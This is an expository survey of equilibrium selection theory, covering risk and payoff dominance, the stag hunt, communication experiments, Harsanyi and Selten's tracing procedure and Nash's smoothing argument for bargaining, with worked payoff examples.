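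Risk dominance can fail to predict behaviour even in a two-by-two game. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment on such a game with two strict equilibria, one of which was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Only half of the subjects chose the strategy belonging to that equilibrium.

### Cycles and attempted repairs

Risk dominance compares two equilibria at a time, and in larger games the comparisons can go round in a circle. Van Damme refers to an example in Harsanyi and Selten's book. A simpler one has three strict equilibria, in which both players choose P, both choose Q or both choose R:

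| | Player 2 chooses P | Player 2 chooses Q | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses P | 4, 4 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 chooses Q | 0, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses R | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 4, 4 |

If both players choose P, either of them loses 4 by switching to Q. If both choose Q, either loses only 2 by switching to P. The products of the two players' losses are 16 and 4, so P risk-dominates Q. By the same calculation, Q risk-dominates R and R risk-dominates P, so no equilibrium risk-dominates both of the others. The cycle is possible because the loss from leaving an equilibrium depends on which alternative the player switches to. No cycle can arise among the efficient agreements in the two bargaining games, because the agreement with the larger Nash product always risk-dominates the other.

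*Unique solutions for strategic games* (Güth and Kalkofen, 1989) replaces risk dominance with resistance dominance, a relation that has no cycles. A player's resistance at one equilibrium against another is the highest probability that the other players will switch at which the player would still prefer to stay. In the first example, player 1's resistance at A against B is 0.67, and player 2's is 0.37. Güth and Kalkofen combine the players' resistances into a single number for each pair of equilibria. For each equilibrium, they then list how strongly the other equilibria resist it, and select the one that faces the weakest resistance, comparing the highest number on each list first. Van Damme considers their theory incomplete, because there are several ways to combine the individual resistances and the choice can change the solution.

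*An axiomatic theory of a risk dominance measure for bipolar games* (Selten 1995) uses eleven axioms to derive a measure of how strongly one equilibrium dominates another in certain games where each player has two strategies. According to the abstract of Selten's 1993 working paper, the measure is a weighted average of the logarithms of the players' loss ratios, with weights that reflect how much the players influence each other's payoffs. In the first example, the ratio of the loss at A to the loss at B is 2 for player 1 and 0.58 for player 2. With equal weights, their logarithms average 0.07, and the positive sign favours A. In the unanimity game, the same calculation gives the Nash solution an advantage of only 0.004 over the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Ordinary risk dominance does not distinguish between these margins. Selten intended the measure as one component of a selection theory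 that he had not yet fully specified.

Also in 1995, Harsanyi proposed to give up pairwise comparisons and look for the least risky equilibrium among all of them at once.

Van Damme and Carlsson found that risk dominance and resistance dominance both reproduce Nash's result in unanimity games, but can disagree in other games with more than two players. Suppose each player can either take a safe payoff or join a project that pays each player 1 if everyone joins and nothing otherwise. With two players, both criteria select the project if the safe payoff is below 0.5. With three players, risk dominance selects it if the safe payoff is below 0.38, but resistance dominance does so only if the safe payoff is below 0.25. Van Damme and Carlsson attribute such disagreements to different assumptions about how strongly a player expects the others' beliefs and choices to be correlated.

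## When payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict

Harsanyi and Selten's theory also uses a simpler comparison, payoff dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. In bargaining, this rules out wasteful equilibria. Every division that gives something to both players payoff-dominates the equilibrium in which both demand the full 100 dollars. If both players are risk-neutral, any division that gives each more than 30 dollars also payoff-dominates the equilibrium in which each randomizes between demanding 30 and 70 dollars.

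Payoff dominance cannot rank the efficient divisions, so it does not conflict with risk dominance there. The two criteria can conflict when the players also have a safe but inefficient alternative.

### The stag hunt

The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Van Damme uses these payoffs:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
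|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two strict equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Both players do better in the first. But if player 1 thinks player 2 will hunt stag with probability p, she expects 4p from hunting stag and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from hunting hare. She should hunt stag only if p is at least two-thirds. A player who deviates alone loses 1 at the stag equilibrium and 2 at the hare equilibrium. The product of the two players' losses is 1 at the stag equilibrium and 4 at the hare equilibrium, so hare risk-dominates stag.

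Players' attitudes to risk can make payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict. In an example from *Playing it Safe*, each player gets 16 dollars if both choose the first action and 8 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets nothing and the other gets 7. Against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action, the first yields 8 dollars on average and the second 7.5, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant for risk-neutral players. If utility is the square root of the dollar payoff, the average utilities are 2 and 2.74, and the 8-dollar equilibrium becomes risk-dominant.

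### Can talking create trust?

Harsanyi and Selten selected the stag equilibrium in 1988 because they assumed that rational players can rely on collective rationality. A natural defence is that the hunters could agree beforehand to hunt stag.

Robert Aumann challenged that defence in 1990. Player 1 wants player 2 to hunt stag whatever she intends to do herself. If she hunts stag, she gets 4 instead of 0 when he does the same, and if she hunts hare, she gets 3 instead of 2 when he hunts stag. She would therefore promise to hunt stag in either case, so he learns nothing about her intentions from her promise. Aumann's own version of the game was riskier, with 9 for each player at the efficient equilibrium and 7 at the safe one. The payoffs in Charness (1998), *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, imply that a player in that game needs to be at least seven-eighths sure that the other will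 aim for the efficient equilibrium before doing so herself.

Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order of decisions matters. If a player first decides what to do and then what to say, Aumann's criticism is compelling. If she speaks first, it is less clearly so, because if she expects player 2 to believe her promise, her best reply is to keep it.

Harsanyi and Selten discussed Aumann's argument in the postscript to their book. They conceded that free communication might not help, and that players could not be expected to reach the better equilibrium unless "payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept they are using". The priority of payoff dominance is therefore an assumption about rational players, and someone who defines rationality in individual terms need not accept it.

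Harsanyi later abandoned payoff dominance as a selection criterion. Charness quotes him as writing in 1993 that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to use only risk dominance. According to van Damme, *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) does not use payoff comparisons.

An appeal to collective rationality must also specify which group counts. In another of van Damme's examples, player 3 can end the game at once, which gives all three players 1, or let players 1 and 2 continue. Those two can then coordinate on an outcome that gives everyone 2, or on one that gives them 3 each and player 3 nothing. The plan that gives everyone 2 payoff-dominates ending the game. But once player 3 has let the game continue, players 1 and 2 both prefer the outcome that leaves him with nothing. If efficiency for a group is a reason to act, players 1 and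 2 then have a reason to abandon the plan that gives everyone 2.

### Team reasoning and virtual bargaining

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach defended efficient play by appealing to team reasoning. A player who reasons this way asks what "we" should do rather than what "I" should do, finds the best combination of actions for the group, and does her part, which in the stag hunt means hunting stag.

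The favourite example of team reasoning's proponents is the Hi-Lo game, in which both players get 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently. Lo is a best reply for anyone who expects the other to choose it, yet Hi seems the obvious choice. *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games* (Radzvilas 2016) reports that people choose Hi over 90 per cent of the time. This is evidence against a theory that treats the two equilibria alike, but it does not favour team reasoning over risk dominance, because Hi is also risk-dominant. Team reasoning and risk dominance differ in the stag hunt, where a team reasoner gets nothing if her partner reasons individually and hunts hare. If she cares about her own payoff, she still needs to be two-thirds sure that he will hunt stag before she does so herself.

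Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed a related theory in 2014. A virtual bargainer asks what the players would agree to do if they could negotiate openly, and then does it. As Radzvilas explains, their model selects the agreement with the largest Nash product among those that players could sustain without outside enforcement. If the disagreement point in the stag hunt is that both hunt hare, each player gains 2 by agreeing to hunt stag, so the virtual bargainers hunt stag.

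Radzvilas objects that the stag hunt and similar games do not specify a disagreement point. Any of their equilibria could serve as one, so the players face a new selection problem before they can calculate the Nash product. Even when they agree on the disagreement point, several equilibria may have the same Nash product. In one of his games, three equilibria give the players 17 and 2, 2 and 17, or 5 each, and disagreement gives each of them 1, so the Nash product is 16 for all three.

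His own proposal counts how many better equilibria each player gives up. At 17 and 2, player 1 gives up none and player 2 gives up two. At 5 each, both give up one, so this is the balanced solution. The method needs no disagreement point, but it ignores the size of the gains. If the middle equilibrium gave each player only 2.1, the count would be the same, although each player would be giving up almost 15 to avoid an outcome only 0.1 worse.

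### What people do in experiments

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied a larger version of the problem in 1990. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A person's earnings rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with their own effort. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a person who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. These large groups quickly moved towards the lowest effort, while small fixed groups converged on the efficient outcome, in which everyone chose 7.

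A simplified calculation shows why group size matters. Suppose everyone chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if the chance that all the others do so is at least 50 per cent. A player with one partner needs to be only 50 per cent sure that the partner will choose 7, but a player with 14 others who choose independently needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each.

According to *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), many researchers took two early sets of experiments as evidence that coordination failure is common. Later results are more mixed. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data on 970 subjects from eight earlier stag hunt experiments. In games where hare was risk-dominant, the share of subjects hunting stag by the eighth round ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across sessions.

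They also ran a new experiment in which subjects played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Each player got 90 points if both hunted stag and 60 if both hunted hare. The games differed only in the payoffs when one player hunted stag and the other hunted hare. The table shows four of the games.

| Hare against stag | Stag against hare | Confidence needed to hunt stag | Hunted stag in round 1 | Hunted stag in round 15 |
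|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance correctly predicts the results in the middle rows. Payoff dominance predicts that everyone will hunt stag in all four games, while risk dominance predicts that everyone will do so in the first two and nobody in the last two. Across all 16 games, subjects hunted stag more often when doing so required less confidence that their partner would too, but the relation was far from exact.

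Dislike of risk does not seem to explain these results. In a second version of the experiment, points were chances of winning a fixed prize of 35 dollars, so subjects who maximised expected utility should have tried to maximise their average points whatever their attitude to risk. Behaviour hardly changed. The number of games mattered more. Subjects hunted stag significantly more often when they played only one game than when they played the same game alongside 15 other games. A theory that selects an equilibrium from one game's payoffs alone cannot explain this difference.

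Experiments on communication give Aumann partial support. In a game that Russell Cooper and colleagues studied in 1992, the safe action always paid 800 points, while the risky one paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Pairs never reached the efficient outcome without messages, but they did so in 53 per cent of cases when one player could send a message and in 90 per cent when both could. Aumann's argument does not apply to this game, because a player who intends to choose the safe action gains nothing by misleading the other.

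In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) compared this game with one that met Aumann's condition. In the second game, the safe action paid 900 points if the other player took the risk and 700 if he did not. The 160 subjects played ten rounds against different opponents, and in some sessions both players announced their intentions before choosing. Communication raised the rate of efficient outcomes from 2 to 70 per cent in Cooper's game, but only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent in the second. Even when both players had announced the risky action, fewer than half of the choices in the second game followed the announcement. Mismatches rose from 27 to 47 per cent of outcomes.

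Charness found communication much more effective in games of Aumann's type when only one player sent a message. When the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, 86 per cent of pairs reached the efficient outcome, compared with 19 per cent without messages. When the sender chose the action first, subjects chose the risky action only 52 per cent of the time after a message announcing it, and the results did not differ significantly from those without messages. This difference fits Farrell's distinction but is difficult to explain with Aumann's argument alone, since the sender has the same incentive to mislead in both orders.

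### Bargainers with a safe alternative

The same conflict can arise in the 100-dollar example if each player can withdraw and take 20 dollars for certain. Suppose each player either withdraws or claims their share under the Nash solution, which is 66.7 dollars for player 1 and 33.3 dollars for player 2. A player who claims a share gets nothing if the other withdraws. Both claiming and both withdrawing are strict equilibria. Both players get more when both claim, so that equilibrium payoff-dominates withdrawal, which leaves 60 of the 100 dollars unused.

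Player 1 should claim her share if she is at least 20/66.7 = 30 per cent sure that player 2 will claim his. Because of his square-root utility, player 2 needs to be at least √20/√33.3 = 77 per cent sure that she will claim hers. These thresholds add up to more than 100 per cent, so withdrawal risk-dominates the Nash solution. It also risk-dominates every other division of the money, because the sum is lowest when player 1 gets about 53 dollars, and even there it is 103 per cent. If player 2's utility were linear in money, each player would need to be only 40 per cent sure of the other to claim half, and equal division would risk-dominate withdrawal.

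A theory that gives priority to payoff dominance rules out withdrawal and then uses risk dominance to choose a division. A theory that uses only pairwise risk dominance predicts that these two players will not bargain, although many divisions would make both better off.

Communication could help them, because withdrawal pays 20 dollars whatever the other player does. As in Cooper's game, a player who plans to withdraw has no reason to promise to stay in. But if withdrawing paid 25 dollars when the other player stayed in, even a player who planned to withdraw would want the other to stay in, and Aumann's objection would apply again.

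## The tracing procedure and the full Harsanyi–Selten theory

Payoff dominance and risk dominance are parts of a larger procedure that Harsanyi and Selten designed to select one equilibrium in every finite game. Comparing products of deviation losses is not enough in larger games, where a player who is unsure which of two equilibria to expect may do best with an action that belongs to neither. There, risk dominance depends on how the players form their expectations. They start with rough guesses about what the others will do, then revise their guesses and plans until these are consistent. Harsanyi had already worked out the method of revision in *The tracing procedure* (1975).

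### The first guess

When two equilibria are in contention, the players form their first guesses about each other as they did in the demand game. Each assumes that the other assigns some probability to the first equilibrium being the solution and plays a best reply to that belief. Each treats all values of this probability as equally likely, so the first guess, called the prior, gives each of the other's actions a probability equal to the share of values for which that action is the best reply.

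In the earlier comparison of division A (80 dollars for player 1 and 20 for player 2) with division B (40 and 60), the break-even probabilities for A were 0.333 for player 1 and 0.634 for player 2. The priors are therefore that player 1 names A with probability 0.667 and player 2 names A with probability 0.366. Against these priors, player 1 expects 80 × 0.366 = 29.3 dollars from A and 25.4 from B, while player 2's expected utility is 2.98 from A and 2.58 from B. Both players name A, and because this is an equilibrium, neither has a reason to revise.

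In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, the players' first choices always match unless there is a tie. If r₁ and r₂ are the break-even probabilities for A, player 1's first choice is A when 1 − r₂ > r₁, and player 2's is A when 1 − r₁ > r₂. Both conditions reduce to r₁ + r₂ < 1, which is also the condition for A to be risk dominant under the product-of-losses test.

With more than two players, the prior depends on the debatable assumption that each player expects the others to act alike. In the three-player joint project described earlier, a player with this expectation will join if she thinks the chance that the other two join is above the safe payoff x. The prior probability that she joins is therefore 1 − x, and the earlier threshold of 0.38 comes from the condition (1 − x)² > x. According to van Damme, Werner Güth objected that such linked beliefs can represent a strategic situation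 poorly, and proposed independent beliefs about each opponent. A player would then join only if the product of the two probabilities exceeded x, and the project would risk-dominate the safe option only if x were below about 0.21.

### Following an equilibrium from the prior

In other cases, the best replies to the priors do not form an equilibrium. The linear tracing procedure then moves the players gradually from their priors to the real game. At stage t, a player's payoff from an action is

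(1 − t) × payoff against the prior + t × payoff against the other player's current plan.

The players respond only to their priors at t = 0 and play the real game at t = 1. The procedure follows a path of equilibria as t goes from 0 to 1 and selects the equilibrium at the end. Van Damme interprets t as the players' confidence in the current plans.

The stag hunt from the previous section shows how this works. Each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the priors give player 1 a 0.5 chance of hunting stag and player 2 a 0.9 chance. (The construction above would instead give each a one-third chance, and both would choose hare from the start.) Player 1 initially plans to hunt stag because she expects player 2 to do so. Player 2 is less sure that player 1 will hunt stag, and so plans to hunt hare. The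 table shows their payoffs at different stages while these plans last.

| t | Player 1 from stag | Player 1 from hare | Player 2 from stag | Player 2 from hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 2.90 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.10 | 3.24 | 2.81 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| 0.20 | 2.88 | 2.72 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| 0.26 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.52 | 2.63 |

As t rises, player 1 gives more weight to player 2's actual plan, which is to hunt hare. Stag and hare give her equal payoffs when 0.7(1 − t) = 2t, so she switches to hare at t = 0.26. Player 2 would have switched to stag at t = 0.33, when 0.5(1 − t) = t, but by then player 1 has stopped hunting stag. Both now hunt hare, which is an equilibrium at every later stage and in the real game, so the procedure selects it.

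### When both players switch at once

The outcome depends on who switches first. If player 1's prior chance of hunting stag were 0.6 instead of 0.5, player 2 would switch at t = 0.17 and both would hunt stag. At 0.55, both players would want to switch at the same t, and the path would branch to stag, to hare and to the mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts stag with probability two-thirds. The linear procedure gives no single answer in that case. A path from the priors to an equilibrium always exists, and for almost all priors it is unique.

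Harsanyi's logarithmic tracing procedure deals with these cases by adding a term to each player's payoff:

ε(1 − t)α × (sum of the logarithms of the player's action probabilities).

Here ε is a small positive number, and α is the most the player can gain by changing only their own action. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so players never rule out an action completely. If ε is 0.01, for example, player 2 begins the stag hunt by hunting stag about 4 per cent of the time instead of never.

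With this term, there is a single equilibrium at t = 0 and a single smooth path leading from it. The procedure follows the path to t = 1 and then lets ε shrink to zero. If the linear procedure gives a unique answer, the logarithmic one gives the same answer. In the ambiguous stag hunt, the logarithmic procedure selects the mixed equilibrium.

Harsanyi's original argument for this construction had gaps. In 1991 Schanuel and colleagues pointed out that the path might not be a proper curve and the limit might not exist. They also showed that the construction works if we exclude finitely many values of ε.

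### Three postulates and six steps

Harsanyi and Selten based their theory on three postulates:

- The solution recommends exactly one strategy to each player.
- The solution is self-enforcing, so no player can gain by deviating alone.
- The solution depends only on the mathematical structure of the game.

Under the last postulate, the solution cannot depend on names, customs or anything that happened before the game, so the theory must treat players in identical positions identically. A part of a game that is itself a complete game must also have the same solution wherever it occurs. An earlier move therefore cannot signal how a player intends to continue, which conflicts with forward induction.

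Van Damme's account of the theory can be condensed into six steps:

1. **Perturb the game.** Assume that players choose each action by mistake with a small probability. Solve this perturbed game, and then let the probability shrink to zero. This is meant to exclude equilibria that make sense only if nobody ever makes a mistake.
2. **Decompose it.** Find groups of players whose incentives depend only on choices within the group. Solve the smallest groups first and insert their solutions into the rest of the game.
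3. **Remove inferior strategies.** A strategy is inferior if another one is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to some further ones. Merge strategies that are equivalent. If the game can now be decomposed, return to step 2.
4. **Find the candidates.** Look for the smallest sets of strategies that contain every best reply to beliefs about play within the set. A strict equilibrium forms such a set by itself. In larger sets, trace an equilibrium from a prior that gives each strategy the same probability.
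5. **Compare the candidates.** Keep those that the others dominate least, giving payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. Repeat this until no more drop out.
6. **Substitute in case of a tie.** If several candidates remain, average their strategies, trace an equilibrium from that average, and put it in their place. Then resume the comparisons.

In the unanimity version of the 100-dollar example, played in whole dollars, the theory reaches an answer at step 5. The candidates are the divisions that give something to both players. Payoff dominance cannot rank them, so risk dominance selects the 67–33 division, as before.

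Step 6 matters when the players' positions are symmetric. Suppose two risk-neutral players in a unanimity game can name only 80–20 or 20–80. Neither division dominates the other, so the theory traces an equilibrium from a prior that gives each division probability one half. Both players first name the division that favours them, and both want to concede at t = 0.6. The logarithmic procedure breaks this tie by selecting the mixed equilibrium, in which each player names the favourable division with probability 0.8.

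They then agree only 32 per cent of the time, and each expects 16 dollars, although either division would give even the player with the smaller share 20. This is the only equilibrium that treats the players alike, so any theory that satisfies the three postulates must choose it. A custom such as giving the older player the larger share would leave both better off, but players cannot use one under the theory.

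### Mistakes, duplicates and dominated strategies

Because step 1 uses mistakes, the solution depends on how we list the strategies. Each listed action has the same chance of occurring by mistake, so listing an action twice doubles its chance. Van Damme describes a game in which player 2's best choice depends on which of two mistakes player 1 is more likely to make. Player 2's action in the solution therefore depends on which mistake we list twice. The duplicate gives player 1 no new options, so two people modelling the same situation could get different solutions.

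In their book, Harsanyi and Selten also leave open whether the solution always approaches a limit as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero. They cite an unpublished 1977 working paper, which suggests that there should be no difficulty.

Mistakes can also preserve strategies that other theorists would eliminate. *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories* (van Damme, 1990) gives an example in which each player chooses A, B or C. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

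| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B | Other player chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

B is never worse than A and is sometimes better, so it weakly dominates A. Once we remove A, C weakly dominates B. Only C remains, and each player gets 1. But the Harsanyi–Selten solution is B, which gives each player 2.

To see why, suppose that a player expects the other to intend B but to choose A or C by mistake with a small probability ε each. The mistaken A gives B an advantage of 3ε over C, and the mistaken C gives C an advantage of ε over B, so B is better by 2ε. This makes B a strict equilibrium of the perturbed game, and it payoff-dominates C. A theory that used only risk dominance would select C here, and van Damme gives two larger games in which such a theory also selects an equilibrium that repeated elimination would remove.

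How damaging this is depends on whether rational players should keep eliminating weakly dominated strategies. B becomes dominated only after A is eliminated, yet the possibility of A makes B attractive. Van Damme cites Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg, who showed that players with slight doubts about each other's payoffs can justify only one round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies. After that, they can eliminate only strictly dominated ones, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. The Harsanyi–Selten solution survives this cautious procedure.

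Small changes can also make a solution jump. In the traced stag hunt, raising player 1's prior chance of hunting stag from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the result from hare to stag. Any theory that selects one equilibrium must jump in some cases. Suppose hare pays x if both players hunt it and x + 1 if the other hunts stag. The usual stag hunt has x = 2. Stag is the only equilibrium if x is below 0, and hare is the only one if x is above 3. Between 0 and 3 a mixed equilibrium also exists, but its probability of hunting stag rises with x, so following it would not move the players gradually from stag to hare. Risk dominance switches from stag to hare at x = 1.5. The full theory switches at x = 3 because it gives payoff dominance priority.

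### Can any selection be consistent?

Another objection applies to equilibrium selection in general. Consistency requires that, if some players commit to their parts of a solution, the remaining players' parts form a solution of the game left for them. One-person rationality requires that a player with no opponents maximise her payoff. Together, these conditions allow only Nash equilibria as solutions. Norde et al. (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, proved that a theory that meets both conditions and provides a solution for every game cannot rule out any Nash equilibrium.

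We can see the conflict by adding a third player to the stag hunt. Player 3 chooses Yes or No, and after Yes, players 1 and 2 receive the usual stag hunt payoffs. Consider two versions:

- **Hare version:** After No, hare pays players 1 and 2 five more than stag, whatever the other does. Player 3 prefers Yes if player 1 hunts hare more than half the time, and No if she does so less often. In the only equilibrium, player 3 chooses Yes and the others hunt hare.
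- **Stag version:** After No, stag pays players 1 and 2 five more than hare. Player 3 prefers Yes if player 1 hunts stag more than 90 per cent of the time, and No if she does so less often. In the only equilibrium, player 3 chooses Yes and the others hunt stag.

A theory that solves every game must select both of these equilibria. But if player 3 is committed to Yes, players 1 and 2 face the same stag hunt in both versions. Consistency then requires hare and stag to both be solutions of that stag hunt, so the theory has not selected between them.

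Harsanyi and Selten avoid this result by requiring consistency only for groups whose incentives do not depend on outsiders. Player 3 can change the incentives of the other two, so the requirement does not apply to them. One defence of this restriction is that player 3's reasons for choosing Yes carry information that the reduced game omits. In the hare version, Yes is worthwhile only if player 1 is likely to hunt hare. A critic could reply that players who are certain of Yes face the same choices in both versions, and that by Harsanyi and Selten's own postulate only the structure of the game should count.

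### How hard is it to compute the answer?

To reach the same equilibrium independently, each player must also be able to work out what the theory recommends. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the equilibrium selected by the linear tracing procedure is PSPACE-complete, even with two players and priors of the kind that Harsanyi and Selten prescribe. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists do not expect to find a fast general method for them.

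The proof starts from the problem of finding the other end of a line in a very large network, given the point where the line begins. The network's 2ⁿ points form separate lines, loops and isolated points, and a short program calculates which point comes before or after any given one. With n = 50, there are more than a thousand trillion points, and no general shortcut is known. Goldberg and colleagues construct games in which tracing the equilibrium amounts to following such a line. The path need not move steadily towards t = 1, and they also construct examples of the underlying mathematical method in which the path reverses direction an exponential number of times.

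Finding even one Nash equilibrium is also thought to be hard, but checking a proposed one is easy. With the tracing procedure, though, there is no obvious quick way to check that a proposed equilibrium lies at the end of the right path. These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out using the theory in small games.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) applied a slightly modified version of the theory to 1,500 games. They sampled these from 883,320 variants of a game in which two players each choose a whole number. Players typically receive points based on their own number and can earn a bonus that depends on both numbers. The procedure produced an answer in 1,487 games. In the other 13, degenerate cases prevented the code from converging. Of the solved games, 467 had only one symmetric equilibrium, which made a selection rule unnecessary, but one game in the sample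 had 10,051.

This success rate is only weak evidence that the 1988 theory is practical. Manning and Horton's outline of their code does not include the perturbation of step 1, and the code rarely reached the tracing stage. When it did, it used a routine from the game theory software Gambit. If equilibria tied exactly on the measure of risk, the code kept whichever came first in its list. This produces a unique answer, but list order is not part of a game's mathematical structure, so two programs could break the same tie differently.

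The study used the selected equilibria as a benchmark for predicting the choices of about 4,250 people in these games. The benchmark assumed that players followed the equilibrium 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random. It predicted people's choices less well than a uniform forecast, which treated every number as equally likely. On average, language-model agents built for the study gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as the benchmark did, but only 1.22 times as much as the uniform forecast did.

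## Selection by small errors and noisy information

The tracing procedure starts by assuming that every belief the other player might hold is equally likely. Van Damme and Carlsson consider such assumptions more or less ad hoc and prefer to build the uncertainty into the game itself. The theorist adds a little uncertainty to the rules or payoffs, solves the altered game, and lets the uncertainty shrink to zero. If the solutions approach only one equilibrium of the original game, the method selects it.

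Theorists have used small errors to select an equilibrium in two ways. In the bargaining models that follow Nash, both players know the risk that a given pair of demands will fail, and neither has private information. In global games, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error.

### Nash's smoothing argument

Suppose the players in the 100-dollar example must make their demands before they know exactly how much money there is. Let P(T) be the probability that there is enough to cover demands totaling T dollars. P(T) is close to 1 when T is well below 100 and close to 0 when T is well above 100. If player 1 demands x and player 2 demands y, their expected utilities are x × P(x + y) and √y × P(x + y).

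Asking for more raises a player's utility if the demands succeed, but makes success less likely. At the best demand, the two effects are equal in percentage terms:

- for player 1, 1/x = −P′(T)/P(T)
- for player 2, 1/(2y) = −P′(T)/P(T)

The left-hand sides are the proportional rates at which an extra dollar increases each player's utility. The right-hand sides are equal because the risk depends only on the total. So 1/x = 1/(2y), and player 1 demands twice as much as player 2, as in the Nash solution.

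At equal division, by contrast, an extra dollar would add 2 per cent to her utility and about 1 per cent to his. If asking for it reduced the chance of success by 1.5 per cent, she should ask for more and he should ask for less. The percentage gains in utility are Zeuthen's risk limits for a disagreement over a single dollar.

In this example, the two-to-one ratio holds however large the uncertainty is. The uncertainty affects only how much the players leave unclaimed as a safety margin. The table assumes that the amount of money is normally distributed with a mean of 100 dollars.

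| Standard deviation (dollars) | Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.6 | 28.8 | 91% |
| 1 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 66.4 | 33.2 | 99.96% |

The argument works for other utility functions too. Equal proportional marginal gains are the first-order condition for maximising the Nash product, so the demands approach the Nash solution as the uncertainty vanishes.

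### Conditions on the smoothing

Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, describes Nash's own argument as informal and refers readers to Binmore, van Damme, and Osborne and Rubinstein for formal versions. One condition is that the probability of success must fall smoothly as demands rise. Suppose instead that the amount of money is equally likely to be anything between 99 and 101 dollars. Demands that add up to 99 always succeed, but asking for 10 cents more creates a 5 per cent risk of losing everything. Neither player will take that risk for such a small gain. Every division of 99 dollars that gives player 1 at least 2 dollars and player 2 at least 1 is therefore an equilibrium, and many equilibria remain even if the range is narrowed.

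The Nash solution is still the only division that is a limit under every kind of smoothing, so Van Damme and Carlsson call it the only "necessary limit". Whatever the shape of P, the demands that maximise x × √y × P(x + y) form an equilibrium, because each demand is the best reply to the other. These demands approach the Nash solution as the uncertainty vanishes. Other divisions can be limits, but only under some kinds of smoothing.

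The players must also agree about the risk. If player 2 thought each extra dollar was twice as dangerous as player 1 did, the condition would become 2/x = 1/(2y), and player 1 would get 80 dollars. Doubling her relative confidence had the same effect in Dias and Vetschera's version of Zeuthen's model.

Van Essen also notes a criticism, which he traces to Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook, that Nash tailored the smoothing to the structure of the demand game. In Nash's version, demands that slightly exceed the surplus sometimes succeed, so someone else would have to cover the shortfall. Osborne and Rubinstein avoided this by placing the risk only on demands that the surplus could cover, so their players sometimes lose a surplus large enough to meet both demands.

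A small change to the rules can overturn the result. *On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise* lets each player either commit to a demand before learning the size of the surplus or wait until both can see it. When the uncertainty is small, the game has two strict equilibria, and in each, one player takes almost everything. A player whose opponent waits can safely demand nearly all of the surplus. The opponent then does better to wait for what remains than to risk a demand that might exceed it. If players can commit only to making the first offer, the outcome is again close to the Nash solution. So Nash's smoothing selects the balanced division partly because it forces both players to commit before they know the size of the surplus.

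### Bargainers who make errors

Hans Carlsson proposed a more natural source of uncertainty in 1991. A buyer and a seller each submit a price, and random errors change both prices slightly. If the buyer's altered price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at a weighted average of the two. According to Van Essen, Carlsson claimed that an equilibrium of this game approaches the Nash solution as the errors vanish.

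Whether it does so depends on the weights. In terms of the 100-dollar example, the weights determine who gets any money left over when the two altered demands add up to less than 100. Suppose player 1 gets a share λ of the leftover money and player 2 gets the rest. If she demands another dollar and the players still agree, she gains only 1 − λ, because she would have received λ of that dollar anyway. By the same reasoning, he gains λ. For small errors, the condition for equilibrium becomes

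(1 − λ)/x = λ/(2y).

If the players share leftover money equally, the division approaches the Nash solution as the errors shrink to zero. If player 1 gets three-quarters of the leftover money, the limit is 40 dollars for her and 60 for player 2, because she has less reason to press her demand. If she gets only a quarter, her limit is 85.7 dollars. The sharing rule still determines the limit even though the amount left over also shrinks to zero. In general, the limit is a weighted Nash solution.

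Van Essen also found mistakes in Carlsson's proof. Because the errors are bounded, the formula for a player's expected payoff changes with the distance between the two prices, but Carlsson used a single formula throughout. Van Essen therefore advises scepticism about the claims in Carlsson's paper, including the one about convergence.

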